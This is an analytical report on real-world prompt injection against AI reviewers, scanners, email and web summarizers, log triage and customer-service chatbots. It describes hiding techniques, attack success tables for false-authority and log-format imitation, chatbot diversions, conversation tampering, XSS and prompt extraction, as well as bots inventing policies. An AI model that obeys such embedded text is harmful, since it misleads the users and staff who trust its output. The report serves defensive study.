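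The best evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory comes from conference organizers who used it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered two policies for its 2026 reviews, one of which banned language models. Library Learning Space (2026), summarizing a Nature report, explains that the organizers hid instructions in the papers they sent out so that a model writing a review would leave telltale signs in it. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke rules they had agreed to, and that the conference rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. In these cases, ordinary users' software followed a hidden instruction without the users noticing. However, the organizers did not ask for a better score, and nobody knows how many other models ignored the text.

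Authors can also influence a model without hiding anything. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that rewriting a paper once with a language model raised its review score. Most conferences forbid hidden instructions and reject papers that contain them, but no current policy forbids such a rewrite.

### A scam advertisement

In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes hidden text on the page instructing any AI reviewer to approve the advertisement and claiming that a compliance team had already checked it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind against advertisement review.

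That text would not have helped the page get past a list of banned words or addresses, so a platform that replaced its rules with a general model would have a new weakness. Unit 42 did not name any platform that had accepted the page, and knew of no confirmed success against a working advertisement checker.

### Malware that makes the scanner refuse

A malware sample uploaded from the Netherlands in early June 2025 contained a plain-English instruction to report that the file was clean. The security company Check Point found the sample and tested it on its own AI analysis system. According to the company's *AI Evasion*, the model classified the file as malicious and flagged the attempted injection. A report in the AI Incident Database notes that the text also failed against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Parts of the program didn't work, so it may have been an experiment. *Adversarial deception*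 (2026) reports that in March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs code for its customers, found scripts on its service containing text aimed at its detection software.

In June 2026, attackers in a campaign called Hades put malicious code into packages that programmers download, mostly for science and machine learning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hades malware campaign now tricks AI bots*. Some files began with a request for help with nuclear and biological weapons, written as a long comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. The attackers apparently hoped that a model's safety training would make it refuse before it reached the malicious code. The security company Socket, which found the files, said that Anthropic's Claude did stop its analysis in a test, according to Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026).

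Of the malware cases, Hades has the best evidence of an effect on a current model. A signature scanner has no safety training and cannot refuse a file, so the weakness comes with the general model. According to an account quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), signatures and checks on a program's behaviour still work against these files. A company that adds a model to its existing scanner therefore keeps its old protection if the model cannot overrule the other checks and nobody treats a refusal as a clean result.

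### A plaintiff's filing in Connecticut

On July 24, 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against a medical company filed a motion containing hidden text in a Connecticut court. The text instructed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with him and help reverse a clerk's decision. According to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026), Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. Bush and Gray describe his August 6 decision as apparently the first in the United States to punish such an attempt against a court.

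The attempt could not have worked on the court, which does not use AI to review filings. Masnick's (2026) *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* recounts that the plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's systems, but that he also hid jokes in later filings, including one on the morning of his hearing. The judge let the lawsuit continue but made him file on paper from then on. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes a test in which ChatGPT was told to decide the motion. It ruled against the motion and reported the hidden text when asked.

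*Prompt Injection in a Brazilian Courtroom* reports that a labour court's AI system, Galileu, detected an attempted prompt injection in the hidden text of a filing, and that the judge imposed a fine of 10% of the value of the claim. Masnick mentions tests by lawyers in which some models pointed out hidden text and others did not. The danger is greatest where a judge relies on an AI-generated summary, because one side could then influence the judge through text that neither the judge nor the other side has seen.

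### Comparison with keyword stuffing

As a form of search engine optimization (SEO), website owners used to fill pages with hidden keywords so that search engines would rank them higher. Job applicants later did the same with CVs. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, treats the Connecticut filing as a return of that trick. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, called the hidden text in papers an obvious extension of what applicants were doing with CVs.

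*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real CVs, supports the view that most applicants who hide text are still writing for a keyword matcher. It flagged hidden text in 2,030 of 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ, or about 1%. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text contained only material such as skills and job requirements, with no instructions. In the set of CVs that went back furthest, the rate of hidden text was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back at 0.67% by late 2025.

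Zhang and colleagues call all of this prompt injection. If only text containing an instruction counts, their percentages imply about 140 cases, or one CV in 1,400. These counts are rough. About one in seven of the flagged CVs was probably a false alarm. The researchers found nothing hidden in 100 CVs that the software had passed, but a sample that small could easily contain no hidden text even if 2% of the passed CVs had some. They did not measure whether any of the text affected a hiring decision.

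The comparison with keyword stuffing holds better for how the text is hidden than for what it does. A hidden keyword can earn credit only for that keyword, so an applicant who lists every required skill can only tie with others who have them all. The sentences in Baxi's experiment listed no skills, yet they raised a CV above those of better-qualified applicants. Keyword stuffing also could not make a signature scanner skip a file.

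Zhang and colleagues tested three general prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two detectors caught only 5 and 7 of the 100, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other part of a CV. The third caught 87 but flagged so many CVs without hidden text that fewer than one alert in a hundred was correct. The team's own detector checks whether the text is visible on the page. As with phishing emails, this check doesn't catch visible claims, such as the self-praise in Baxi's experiment.

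## Summaries of email, web pages and logs

A summary has no single correct version, so its errors are harder to count than those of a phishing filter, whose verdicts are either right or wrong. If a summarizer keeps three of an email's five points, there are ten possible selections, or sixty if the order counts, before any differences in wording. Many of these would be acceptable, so an attacker can do harm with a summary that contains no false sentence. For example, a dishonest supplier might want the summary to omit the deadline for cancelling an order, so that the customer misses it but the supplier can later show that the email stated it.

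Gmail and Outlook show the summary in their own panel, and the recipient often reads it without opening the original email. A lie that a sender gets into the summary appears under the product's name, while a lie in the visible email comes from a stranger whose address the recipient can check.

Extractive summarizers already had part of this weakness. If one read hidden text, it could copy out a hidden sentence that scored well, including a false warning, but a hidden request to leave out the email's true contents would have had no effect. An attacker can ask an instruction-following model for both changes, and a 100-token summary can carry far more information than a filter's one-bit verdict.

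### A false warning in Gmail

Figueroa (2025) showed in *Phishing For Gemini* that Gemini's summaries in Gmail could include a security warning that Google had not written. He published the finding in July 2025 for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI products. The attacker adds hidden text to an ordinary email. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini processes the hidden text along with the rest. Its summary then includes a warning that someone has compromised the recipient's Gmail password, with the attacker's telephone number as the one to call.

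The email needs no link or attachment, so a filter that looks for those finds nothing. Figueroa rated the risk moderate, because an attacker could send such emails in bulk but each victim would have to ask for a summary and act on it. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had already published countermeasures.

Google spokesperson Ross Richendrfer told IT Brew, for its article *In summary*, that the company had not yet seen active attacks of this kind. His statement carries some weight because Google handles an enormous amount of email, but the company could count only the attacks it recognized. Kev Breen of the security company Immersive found that the technique still worked on July 15, five days after publication. However, the summary in Breen's test began by mentioning a hidden warning in the email's signature, so an attentive reader would have had reason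 to be suspicious.

After the disclosure, Google said it keeps a collection of malicious instructions and trains its models not to respond to them, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Gemini also removes suspicious links from summaries and asks the user to confirm actions such as deleting tasks. Removing links would not have stopped 0DIN's published attack, which used a telephone number. Figueroa recommended also searching the finished summary for telephone numbers and urgent security language.

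Google explains on a help page that Gemini may warn the user about an email, leave out the malicious part, or decline to summarize it. Declining does little harm, since the user can still open the email. But all three responses depend on recognizing the attack. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research company Gartner, suggested to IT Brew that an attacker could put a visible command in a 20-page email. Few people who wanted a summary would read far enough to find it.

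### Three ways to ask Copilot for a summary

In March 2026 the security company Permiso described a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant in *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*. Permiso found that Copilot behaved very differently across three ways of summarizing the same email: the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in the Teams messaging program.

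When the email was short and the added instruction obvious, Copilot detected the instruction and refused to write a summary. Results were less predictable with longer, more natural emails. The Outlook button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the attacker's text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, but it followed the hidden instruction in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add what the attacker had asked for, such as a security alert with a link, after a normal summary.

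Permiso did not publish the number of attempts, so its account can't show how large the differences were. It does show that testing one interface is not enough, even when one company runs them all under the same name. A user who gets a refusal in Outlook may try again in Teams.

Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, thought its effect on readers mattered more than the fact that Copilot followed the attacker's instructions. In *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026), Ahmeti says people have learned to distrust suspicious emails, but "that skepticism does not transfer to AI-generated summaries." This is plausible, and it is the main reason to worry about false summaries, but Permiso offers no experiment with readers to support it. A simple experiment could show a false alert to half the participants in an email and to the other half in a summary, then count the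 clicks in each group.

Permiso reported the problem on January 23, 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft traced part of the cause to the way some versions of its software displayed summaries and handled links. It finished distributing the fix on March 11, the day before Permiso published. Copilot could also place a user's recent Teams messages in an attacker's link, so Microsoft's description of the flaw concerns the disclosure of information rather than false alerts. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public database, includes that description. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation as of March 16.

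An attack may succeed even when the summary looks normal. Notebookcheck describes another Copilot flaw, fixed in August 2026, in which the user received an ordinary summary of a web page while Copilot saved the page's hidden instructions to its long-term memory.

### ChatGPT summaries of web pages

On May 29, 2026, Permiso's *ChatGPhish* extended the attack from emails to web pages. The researchers opened two pages in Firefox and used the browser's option to have ChatGPT summarize them. One was a software project's description on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the other was a page the researchers hosted themselves. In both cases ChatGPT gave a real summary, followed by a false notice with a clickable link.

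In a second version, the notice contained a QR code. A person who scans it opens the attacker's site on a phone, where the desktop browser's warnings and the company's web filter don't apply. In a third version, the user only had to request a summary. The answer included an image stored on the attacker's server, and loading it revealed the reader's internet address and when ChatGPT had produced the answer. That is little information, but the attacker could use it to confirm that a particular target had read a particular page.

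Permiso argues that web pages are more dangerous than emails because they don't pass through a mail filter and the victim doesn't have to receive anything. But an attacker can send an email to a chosen person, whereas a malicious web page works only if people visit it and ask for a summary. The attack is most worrying on trusted sites where outsiders can add text, such as GitHub.

OpenAI's response was much less clear than Microsoft's. Permiso submitted a report on April 29, and OpenAI marked it as not reproducible the next day. Permiso sent a fuller version on May 1, which OpenAI marked first as "not applicable" and then as a duplicate, which implies that someone else had reported the issue earlier. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* concluded from this timeline that OpenAI had not yet fixed the problem. Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment, but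 its *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) included none as of June 1. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a fix since, so it is uncertain whether the attack still works.

In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Ahmeti calls the flaw a problem of trust boundaries rather than of the model. This is right about links and images, because the program that displays the answer can block a third-party image or label a link as coming from the page, whatever the model has written. But the program can't check whether a plain sentence is true, so a false telephone number or price would still reach the reader.

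A false summary can do more harm when the product can also act for the user. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw in BrowserOS, a browser with a built-in AI agent, that let hidden instructions in an article produce a summary meant to persuade the reader to approve an authorization step. Version 0.32.0 fixed the flaw.

All these findings were proofs of concept, in which researchers attacked their own accounts. In October 2026, Barracuda and Sublime Security found emails containing hidden instructions for inbox assistants, which suggests that criminals have since started using this kind of attack.

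### Wrong summaries without an attacker

Summaries can also be wrong when nobody has interfered with them. Apple introduced summaries of phone notifications in October 2024. One, which 9to5Mac calls especially egregious, appeared under the BBC's name and falsely claimed that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. Another, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*, falsely announced the arrest of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

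The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* notes that these summaries appeared to come from within the news organizations' own apps. Readers could therefore blame the BBC for Apple's mistake, just as a Gmail user could think a stranger's warning came from Google. Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. It restored the summaries in iOS 26 with a notice that summarization might change a headline's meaning and that readers should verify the information, though a reader who verified every summary would save no time.

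These errors follow patterns. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* reports tests of Apple's summarizer on 900 ambiguous social scenarios. The summaries invented an association not in the text 15% of the time, and 72% of these inventions followed a stereotype. A Google model about a third of the size invented associations in only 6% of cases, so the need for a model small enough to run on a phone does not fully explain the errors.

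A wrong summary is an attack if somebody wrote text to cause it. The reader can't tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, because both kinds of summary can be fluent and specific. As with the phishing emails, an investigator would need to rerun the model on the original without the suspicious text to find out whether that text caused the error.

### Tests against a clean copy

Verma and Yadav made that comparison for web pages in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025). They built 141 pages in two versions, one clean and one with an instruction hidden in its code, and had two models summarize both. The models received the page's full code as well as the text a visitor would see. A person then judged whether the instruction had influenced each summary.

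The attack succeeded on 41 of 140 pages (29%) with Llama 4 Scout and on 22 of 140 (16%) with the smaller Gemma 9B. All of these successes came from four of the eight hiding places that Verma and Yadav tried. In their example, a hidden instruction made a model summarize a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate. The voice shows that the model followed the instruction, but a reader would notice it at once. A false price in ordinary prose would be harder to spot, and attacks that change facts may not succeed as often as attacks that change style.

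Verma and Yadav also used software to score how similar each pair of summaries was in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The averages were almost the same for Llama (0.698) and Gemma (0.695), although nearly twice as many attacks had worked on Llama. Much of the difference within each pair therefore probably came from ordinary variation in a model's wording. The researchers could have measured this variation by summarizing each clean page twice. Without that baseline, a low score is poor evidence of an attack.

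In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint ran an experiment with a more serious kind of falsehood and stricter criteria. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an invoice email sent in two versions that looked almost identical in Outlook. One contained 537 visible characters and 472 hidden ones. The researchers defined success in advance, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 summarize each version ten times.

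| What the summary contained | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| False amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Real contact person | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

All ten attacked runs gave false payment details, and none of the ten clean runs did. The false amount was more than five times the real one. The attack also removed the true details, leaving no contradiction that might have alerted the reader. None of the ten attacked summaries mentioned the hidden text.

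The researchers built the summarizer themselves and deliberately left out every safeguard. Their program joined the email's headers and body into a single text and sent it to the model with a two-sentence instruction to summarize it. Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system, and the result does not show how often the attack would succeed against Outlook's or Gmail's own summaries.

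Ten successes out of ten also sounds more conclusive than it is. Even if the runs had been independent, a lower true success rate could have produced the same result. The rate p at which ten successes in a row would happen 5% of the time is given by

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.74

Any rate above 74% would therefore fit the result reasonably well. But the runs were not independent in any useful sense, because the researchers used the same email each time and set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero. The ten runs show that the effect is repeatable for this email, but not how many other emails would produce it.

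The experiment does not show what a thief would gain. The sender also wrote the visible email, and anyone who opened it before paying would see the correct amount. The false figure is dangerous only if a person or program pays based on the summary alone.

### Summaries and labels under the same attacks

Unlike these tests, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) compares summaries with a simpler kind of output. It uses security logs, the records that a company's computers keep of the requests they receive. Security staff search these logs for signs of intrusion, and some now have a language model read them first. An intruder writes part of the record of each request they send, such as the web address requested or the user name tried at a login page. A single request can therefore carry both the intrusion and a message to the model that reads the log.

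The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to label a log entry, summarize it, or recommend what to do about it. They tried four kinds of attack on each task, with 120 malicious entries per condition. For labels, an attack succeeded if the model marked a malicious entry as benign. For summaries, it succeeded if the summary accepted the attacker's instruction, left out the intrusion, or wrongly concluded that the entry was benign. For recommendations, it succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged staff from escalating the case. The table gives the average success rate across the four kinds of attack.

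| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Marking and constrained output | 12% | 16% | 8% |

Summaries had the highest average attack success rate under every defence. Constrained output, which limited the model to templates, more than halved that rate, but the model could still choose a template that suited the attacker.

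The definition of a successful attack explains part of the gap, because it covers more kinds of failure for a summary than for a label. That seems fair, since a summary can go wrong in more ways. Ordinary errors probably explain very little of the gap. One kind of attack, text made to look encoded, never worked on any task, and no summary of those entries left out the intrusion.

The averages conceal large differences between the attacks, however.

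| Attack | Labels, no defence | Summaries, no defence | Labels, constrained | Summaries, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order to disregard earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 33% | 24% |
| Imitation of the log's own format | 17% | 96% | 16% | 38% |
| Text made to look encoded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A false claim of authority worked better on labels than on summaries, so summaries are not always easier to attack. An attacker who used the best method for each task would succeed 68% of the time against undefended labels and 96% against undefended summaries. With constrained output, the rates would be 33% and 38%, a difference within the study's margin of error.

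Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, older model on invented log entries, so the percentages may not hold for current models. Their own work shows how quickly such figures can go out of date. A program they wrote to imitate a model's behaviour, based on the findings of earlier studies, predicted that the plain order would get 92% of malicious entries past an undefended classifier, but none got past the real model.

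### Why a search for false labels fails

A company might try to catch these attacks with software that looks for intrusions the model has declared benign. This works for labels, because a successful attack always produces that word. But in undefended summaries, imitating the log's format succeeded on about 115 of 120 entries and never produced an explicit "benign" label. The four attacks together altered about 182 of the 480 undefended summaries, and only about 8 of those had such a label, so the software would miss more than 95% of the altered summaries.

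A broader search would probably do somewhat better. The paper quotes one altered summary that described an attack on a database as routine traffic and called it benign, so the researchers' count of labels must have left out some statements in running prose. But a summary that omits the intrusion or describes it mildly contains no telltale word to search for.

The monitor has to check the summary against the log entry. In the quoted case, the entry contained an unmistakable sign of the database attack, which an older signature scanner could have found without reading the summary.

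## Customer-service chatbots

Customers can reasonably treat a support bot's reply as the company's own word, so a wrong reply can mislead them and cost the company money. Older bots limited this risk by giving only answers written in advance. The simplest led customers through a menu. Later ones let customers type freely and matched each message to an intent, a purpose the developer had planned for, such as tracking a parcel or requesting a refund.

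The developer collects sample messages for each intent and trains a classifier on them. For a new message, the classifier gives every intent a score, and the program applies a rule like this:

reply = the approved answer for the top-scoring intent, if its score is above a threshold; otherwise, an apology or a transfer to staff

Suppose the threshold is 0.6. "Where is my parcel?" might score 0.92 for tracking, so the bot sends the tracking answer and fills in the delivery date from a database. Asking whether a neighbour can collect the parcel on Sunday might score 0.35 for tracking and 0.30 for opening hours, so the customer gets an apology. Someone who asks for a poem also gets an apology, or at worst the approved answer to a different question. Apart from details filled in from the database, a bot with 50 intents and one apology has only 51 possible replies, so each reply carries at most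 log₂ 51, or about 5.7 bits.

The parcel company DPD UK built a bot of this kind for its app, using Google's Dialogflow software. According to Google Cloud's *DPD UK*, the company sorted customers' queries into four or five types and wrote responses for each. Max Glaisher, a product manager at DPD, said people can say thank you in a million ways, which a decision tree can't handle but a program that matches intents can. DPD expected the bot to handle about 10% of queries, but it handled about 25% at launch and later more than 32%.

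### Why companies replace them

DPD also found that it could answer about 70% of queries immediately, so its bot was resolving only about half of the questions that seemed suitable for it. An intent-based bot fails when a customer asks something nobody foresaw, or asks about two things at once. Adding intents helps, but someone has to write each answer, keep it up to date and translate it.

An instruction-following model can read the company's help pages and answer questions that no one planned for. It can also handle follow-up questions and reply in the customer's language. Lenovo, the computer maker, says its support bot works around the clock in nine languages, with 44 planned. This claim is promotional, but such models do help customers who would otherwise be told that the bot can't answer.

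The same freedom allows a bot to make statements nobody approved, promise things in the company's name, do unrelated work at the company's expense, and produce code that a web page may run. All of these have happened in public, but few reports describe the company's previous bot. Without that information, it is hard to tell a security regression from a weakness in a new product.

| Bot | What came before | What produced the replies | Did someone provoke the failure? |
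|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown, possibly a script | No |
| Tessa, 2023 | Prewritten answers | A generative feature added later | No |
| Chevrolet of Watsonville, 2023 | Unknown | A product built on ChatGPT | Yes, visitors |
| DPD, 2024 | An unspecified "AI element" | Probably a language model | Yes, a customer |
| Cursor, 2025 | Unknown | A language model | No |
| Lenovo, 2025 | Unknown | GPT-4 | Yes, researchers |
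| Eurostar, 2025 | Unknown | Probably a language model | Yes, researchers |
| Woolworths, 2026 | Scripted answers | Old scripts and a language model | No |
| Chipotle, 2026 | A bot launched in 2020 | Disputed | Yes, programmers |

### Wrong answers to honest questions

Tessa is the clearest regression in the table because one of its designers has described the earlier version. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built it for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. The team gave Tessa only prewritten answers because its members thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass, the company running the bot, added a feature in 2022 that could generate new replies. Cass said its contract with NEDA covered the change, while NEDA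 said nobody had told it about the change.

In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its human helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked the bot how it supported people with eating disorders. It advised her to lose one or two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took the bot down less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

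Scripts can give harmful advice too. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity complained about a reply that told users to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass said the reply was scripted, although Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Someone could find and remove that reply, but generated advice has no single line to delete, and NEDA switched off the whole bot.

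Nothing in the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) shows that the airline's chatbot used a language model, though lists of language-model failures often include the case. Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on November 11, 2022, nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its reply indicated that a bereaved passenger could travel first and apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Rivers noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so an employee may have written the wrong answer.

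Rivers, deciding the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a bot. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. This reasoning does not depend on how the bot works, so it would also cover a language model's replies, which a company cannot all read before launch the way it can read 51 approved answers.

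In April 2025, a customer asked the support bot for Cursor, an AI programming tool, about being logged out after switching computers. According to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*, the bot replied that a security policy allowed only one device per subscription. There was no such policy, and some customers cancelled. An intent-based bot could have given that answer only if someone at the company had written it.

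A migration can also leave parts of the old bot in place. In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths found that its assistant, Olive, talked about its mother and gave wrong prices. University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) explains that the remarks probably came from scripts several years old, which the system used when a customer typed something resembling a date of birth. Woolworths deleted the scripts. The price errors got less attention but matter more to customers on a tight budget. The article suggests that they came from a language model without a reliable connection to current prices.

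### Visitors who change the subject

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT. He asked it to write a computer program, and it did, according to Market Realist. After screenshots spread, another visitor got the bot to accept an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe and to call the deal legally binding. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that the deal was not binding, and that Fullpath, the company that supplied the bot, shut it down on the dealership's site.

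The two requests exposed different weaknesses. Writing a program was outside the chatbot's task, just as answering questions was outside Google Translate's. Selling cars is the dealership's business, so a rule against unrelated topics would not have prevented the $1 offer. The offer did no financial harm because everyone involved knew it was a joke, whereas Moffatt had good reason to believe what the airline's bot told passengers.

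Fullpath's chief executive said most people who tried to divert the bot had failed. That is plausible, since only successes go viral, but the company has not published its logs. The Autopian tested Fullpath's bots about a day after the first reports and found they refused any request unrelated to cars. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes a failed attempt to repeat the trick at other dealerships.

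In January 2024, DPD customer Ashley Beauchamp was looking for a missing parcel. The company's chatbot could not find it, transfer him to a person or provide the call centre's number, according to CX Today. He then asked it to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was, and it did both. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that one post about the exchange had 800,000 views within 24 hours. DPD said that it had used an AI element in its chat for years without trouble. It blamed a system update and disabled the element.

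An intent-based bot could not have composed the poem on request, so DPD's chatbot almost certainly used a language model. DPD has not said whether the update introduced the model or removed restrictions on one it already used, and Google Cloud's account of the Dialogflow bot does not identify it as the one that failed. The incident is therefore probably a regression, but DPD's public statements do not prove that the company had just replaced an older bot.

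### Measuring off-task work

A controlled experiment is better evidence than viral posts of how easily visitors can divert these bots. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 plugins that small businesses use to add language-model chatbots to their websites. They recovered the developer's prompt from 219 live bots, and 97% of those prompts included instructions to refuse questions outside the bot's scope, though many of these instructions were loose.

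In eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, the visitor's browser sent the conversation so far with each new message, and the plugin did not check whether the visitor had altered it. A visitor could therefore insert false messages that appeared to come from the bot or, with most of these plugins, from the developer.

Kaya and colleagues measured the effect on their own copy of a water-bottle shop. They tried to make the bot write a short program, repeating each test ten times on up to 11 models. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the program.

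| Developer's prompt | Visitor's own message | False message from the bot | False message from the developer (five OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as a sales agent, with no firm limits | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Refuse unrelated tasks | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Refuse unrelated tasks, including programming | 0% | 15% | 24% |

When visitors could not alter the conversation, a clear instruction to refuse unrelated tasks stopped every attempt. Without that instruction, 11 attempts succeeded, ten of them with Gemini 2.0 Flash. These results suggest that much off-task work is preventable, and that ordinary web security matters as much as the choice of model. However, the researchers did not try advanced attacks, and a visitor who kept rewording the request might have got further. The supplier of the most widely used plugin fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

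Strangers can also influence these bots without opening a chat. Fifteen of the plugins could copy text from the shop's pages, including customer reviews, into the bot's prompt. In a check of 100 online shops, 13 had bots that repeated details from reviews. Anyone who can post a review on such a site can attempt an indirect injection against the next customer who asks about the product. By contrast, an approved answer in an intent-based bot changes only when an employee edits it.

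### Replies that a web page runs as code

Web pages mix text with code, and a browser will run code that a site fails to separate from its text. Attackers have exploited this for decades through cross-site scripting, which makes a trusted site deliver their code to someone else's browser. When a chatbot generates replies instead of choosing from approved answers written by employees, its replies can contain code that a visitor requested, so the website has to treat them as untrusted.

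Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack on Lena, Lenovo's GPT-4 support bot. The outlet's researchers got Lena to produce a reply containing code, which Lenovo's system saved with the conversation. If the visitor then asked for a human, the code also ran in the browser of the employee who opened the chat. It could send the attacker the employee's session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a person logged in. With that cookie, an attacker might have entered the support system as the employee and read other customers' chats.

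Cybernews reported the flaw privately, and Lenovo fixed it. The researchers warned that an attacker might also have been able to run commands on Lenovo's computers, but they did not test this, so the stolen cookie is better evidence of how dangerous the flaw was.

The security company Pen Test Partners found a related fault in Eurostar's chatbot. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) explains that the train operator's server checked only the latest message, so a visitor could alter earlier ones, much as with the plugins. The tester used this to obtain the developer's prompt and to make the bot return web code, which the page displayed without sanitizing it.

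That code appeared only in the tester's own chat window. The server also accepted made-up conversation numbers, which might have let an attacker place code in another customer's chat, but the tester did not test this. Eurostar said the bot had no connection to customer accounts, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. The demonstrated harm was therefore much smaller than at Lenovo. Eurostar fixed the flaws before Pen Test Partners published them.

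### Unbounded consumption

Every reply a public chatbot generates costs the company money, and strangers decide how many to request, which exposes the company to unbounded consumption. When someone runs up the bill to hurt the company financially, security specialists call it a denial-of-wallet attack.

Reports in March 2026 claimed that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot, would write computer programs. A Chipotle spokesperson denied this in CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), saying that the viral image was fake and that Pepper did not use generative AI. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* later reported that two developers had connected Pepper to programming software so that others could use the bot for free, and that Chipotle then changed Pepper to stop them.

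The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Pepper dates from 2020 and runs on software called Amelia. An intent-based bot could not write new programs, so if Gizmodo is right, someone must have added a language model after the launch. The evidence about Amazon is firmer because CIO's reporters themselves got its customer-service bot to do off-task work.

Nik Kale, a security specialist quoted by CIO, estimates that a normal support conversation uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a programming request uses more than 2,000. The cost is

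cost = conversations × tokens per conversation × price per token

Prices vary widely between models, so the table uses two round figures. For comparison, the cost Koide's team reported for GPT-5 works out at about $1.25 per million input tokens, and suppliers usually charge more for output.

| Use in a 30-day month | Tokens | At $1 per million | At $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 normal conversations of 250 tokens | 25 million | $25 | $250 |
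| The same number, with 5% using 2,000 tokens each | 33.75 million | $34 | $338 |
| One program making a 2,000-token request every second | 5,184 million | $5,184 | $51,840 |

Kale warned that a bot with 5% freeloaders could "blow a material hole" in a company's AI budget. In this example, the freeloaders raise the bill by 35%, but that is only $88 a month at the higher price. The 35% figure is probably too high, because the developer's prompt and the help pages also use tokens in every conversation. If the prompt and pages add 3,000 tokens to each conversation, the same freeloaders raise the bill by less than 3%.

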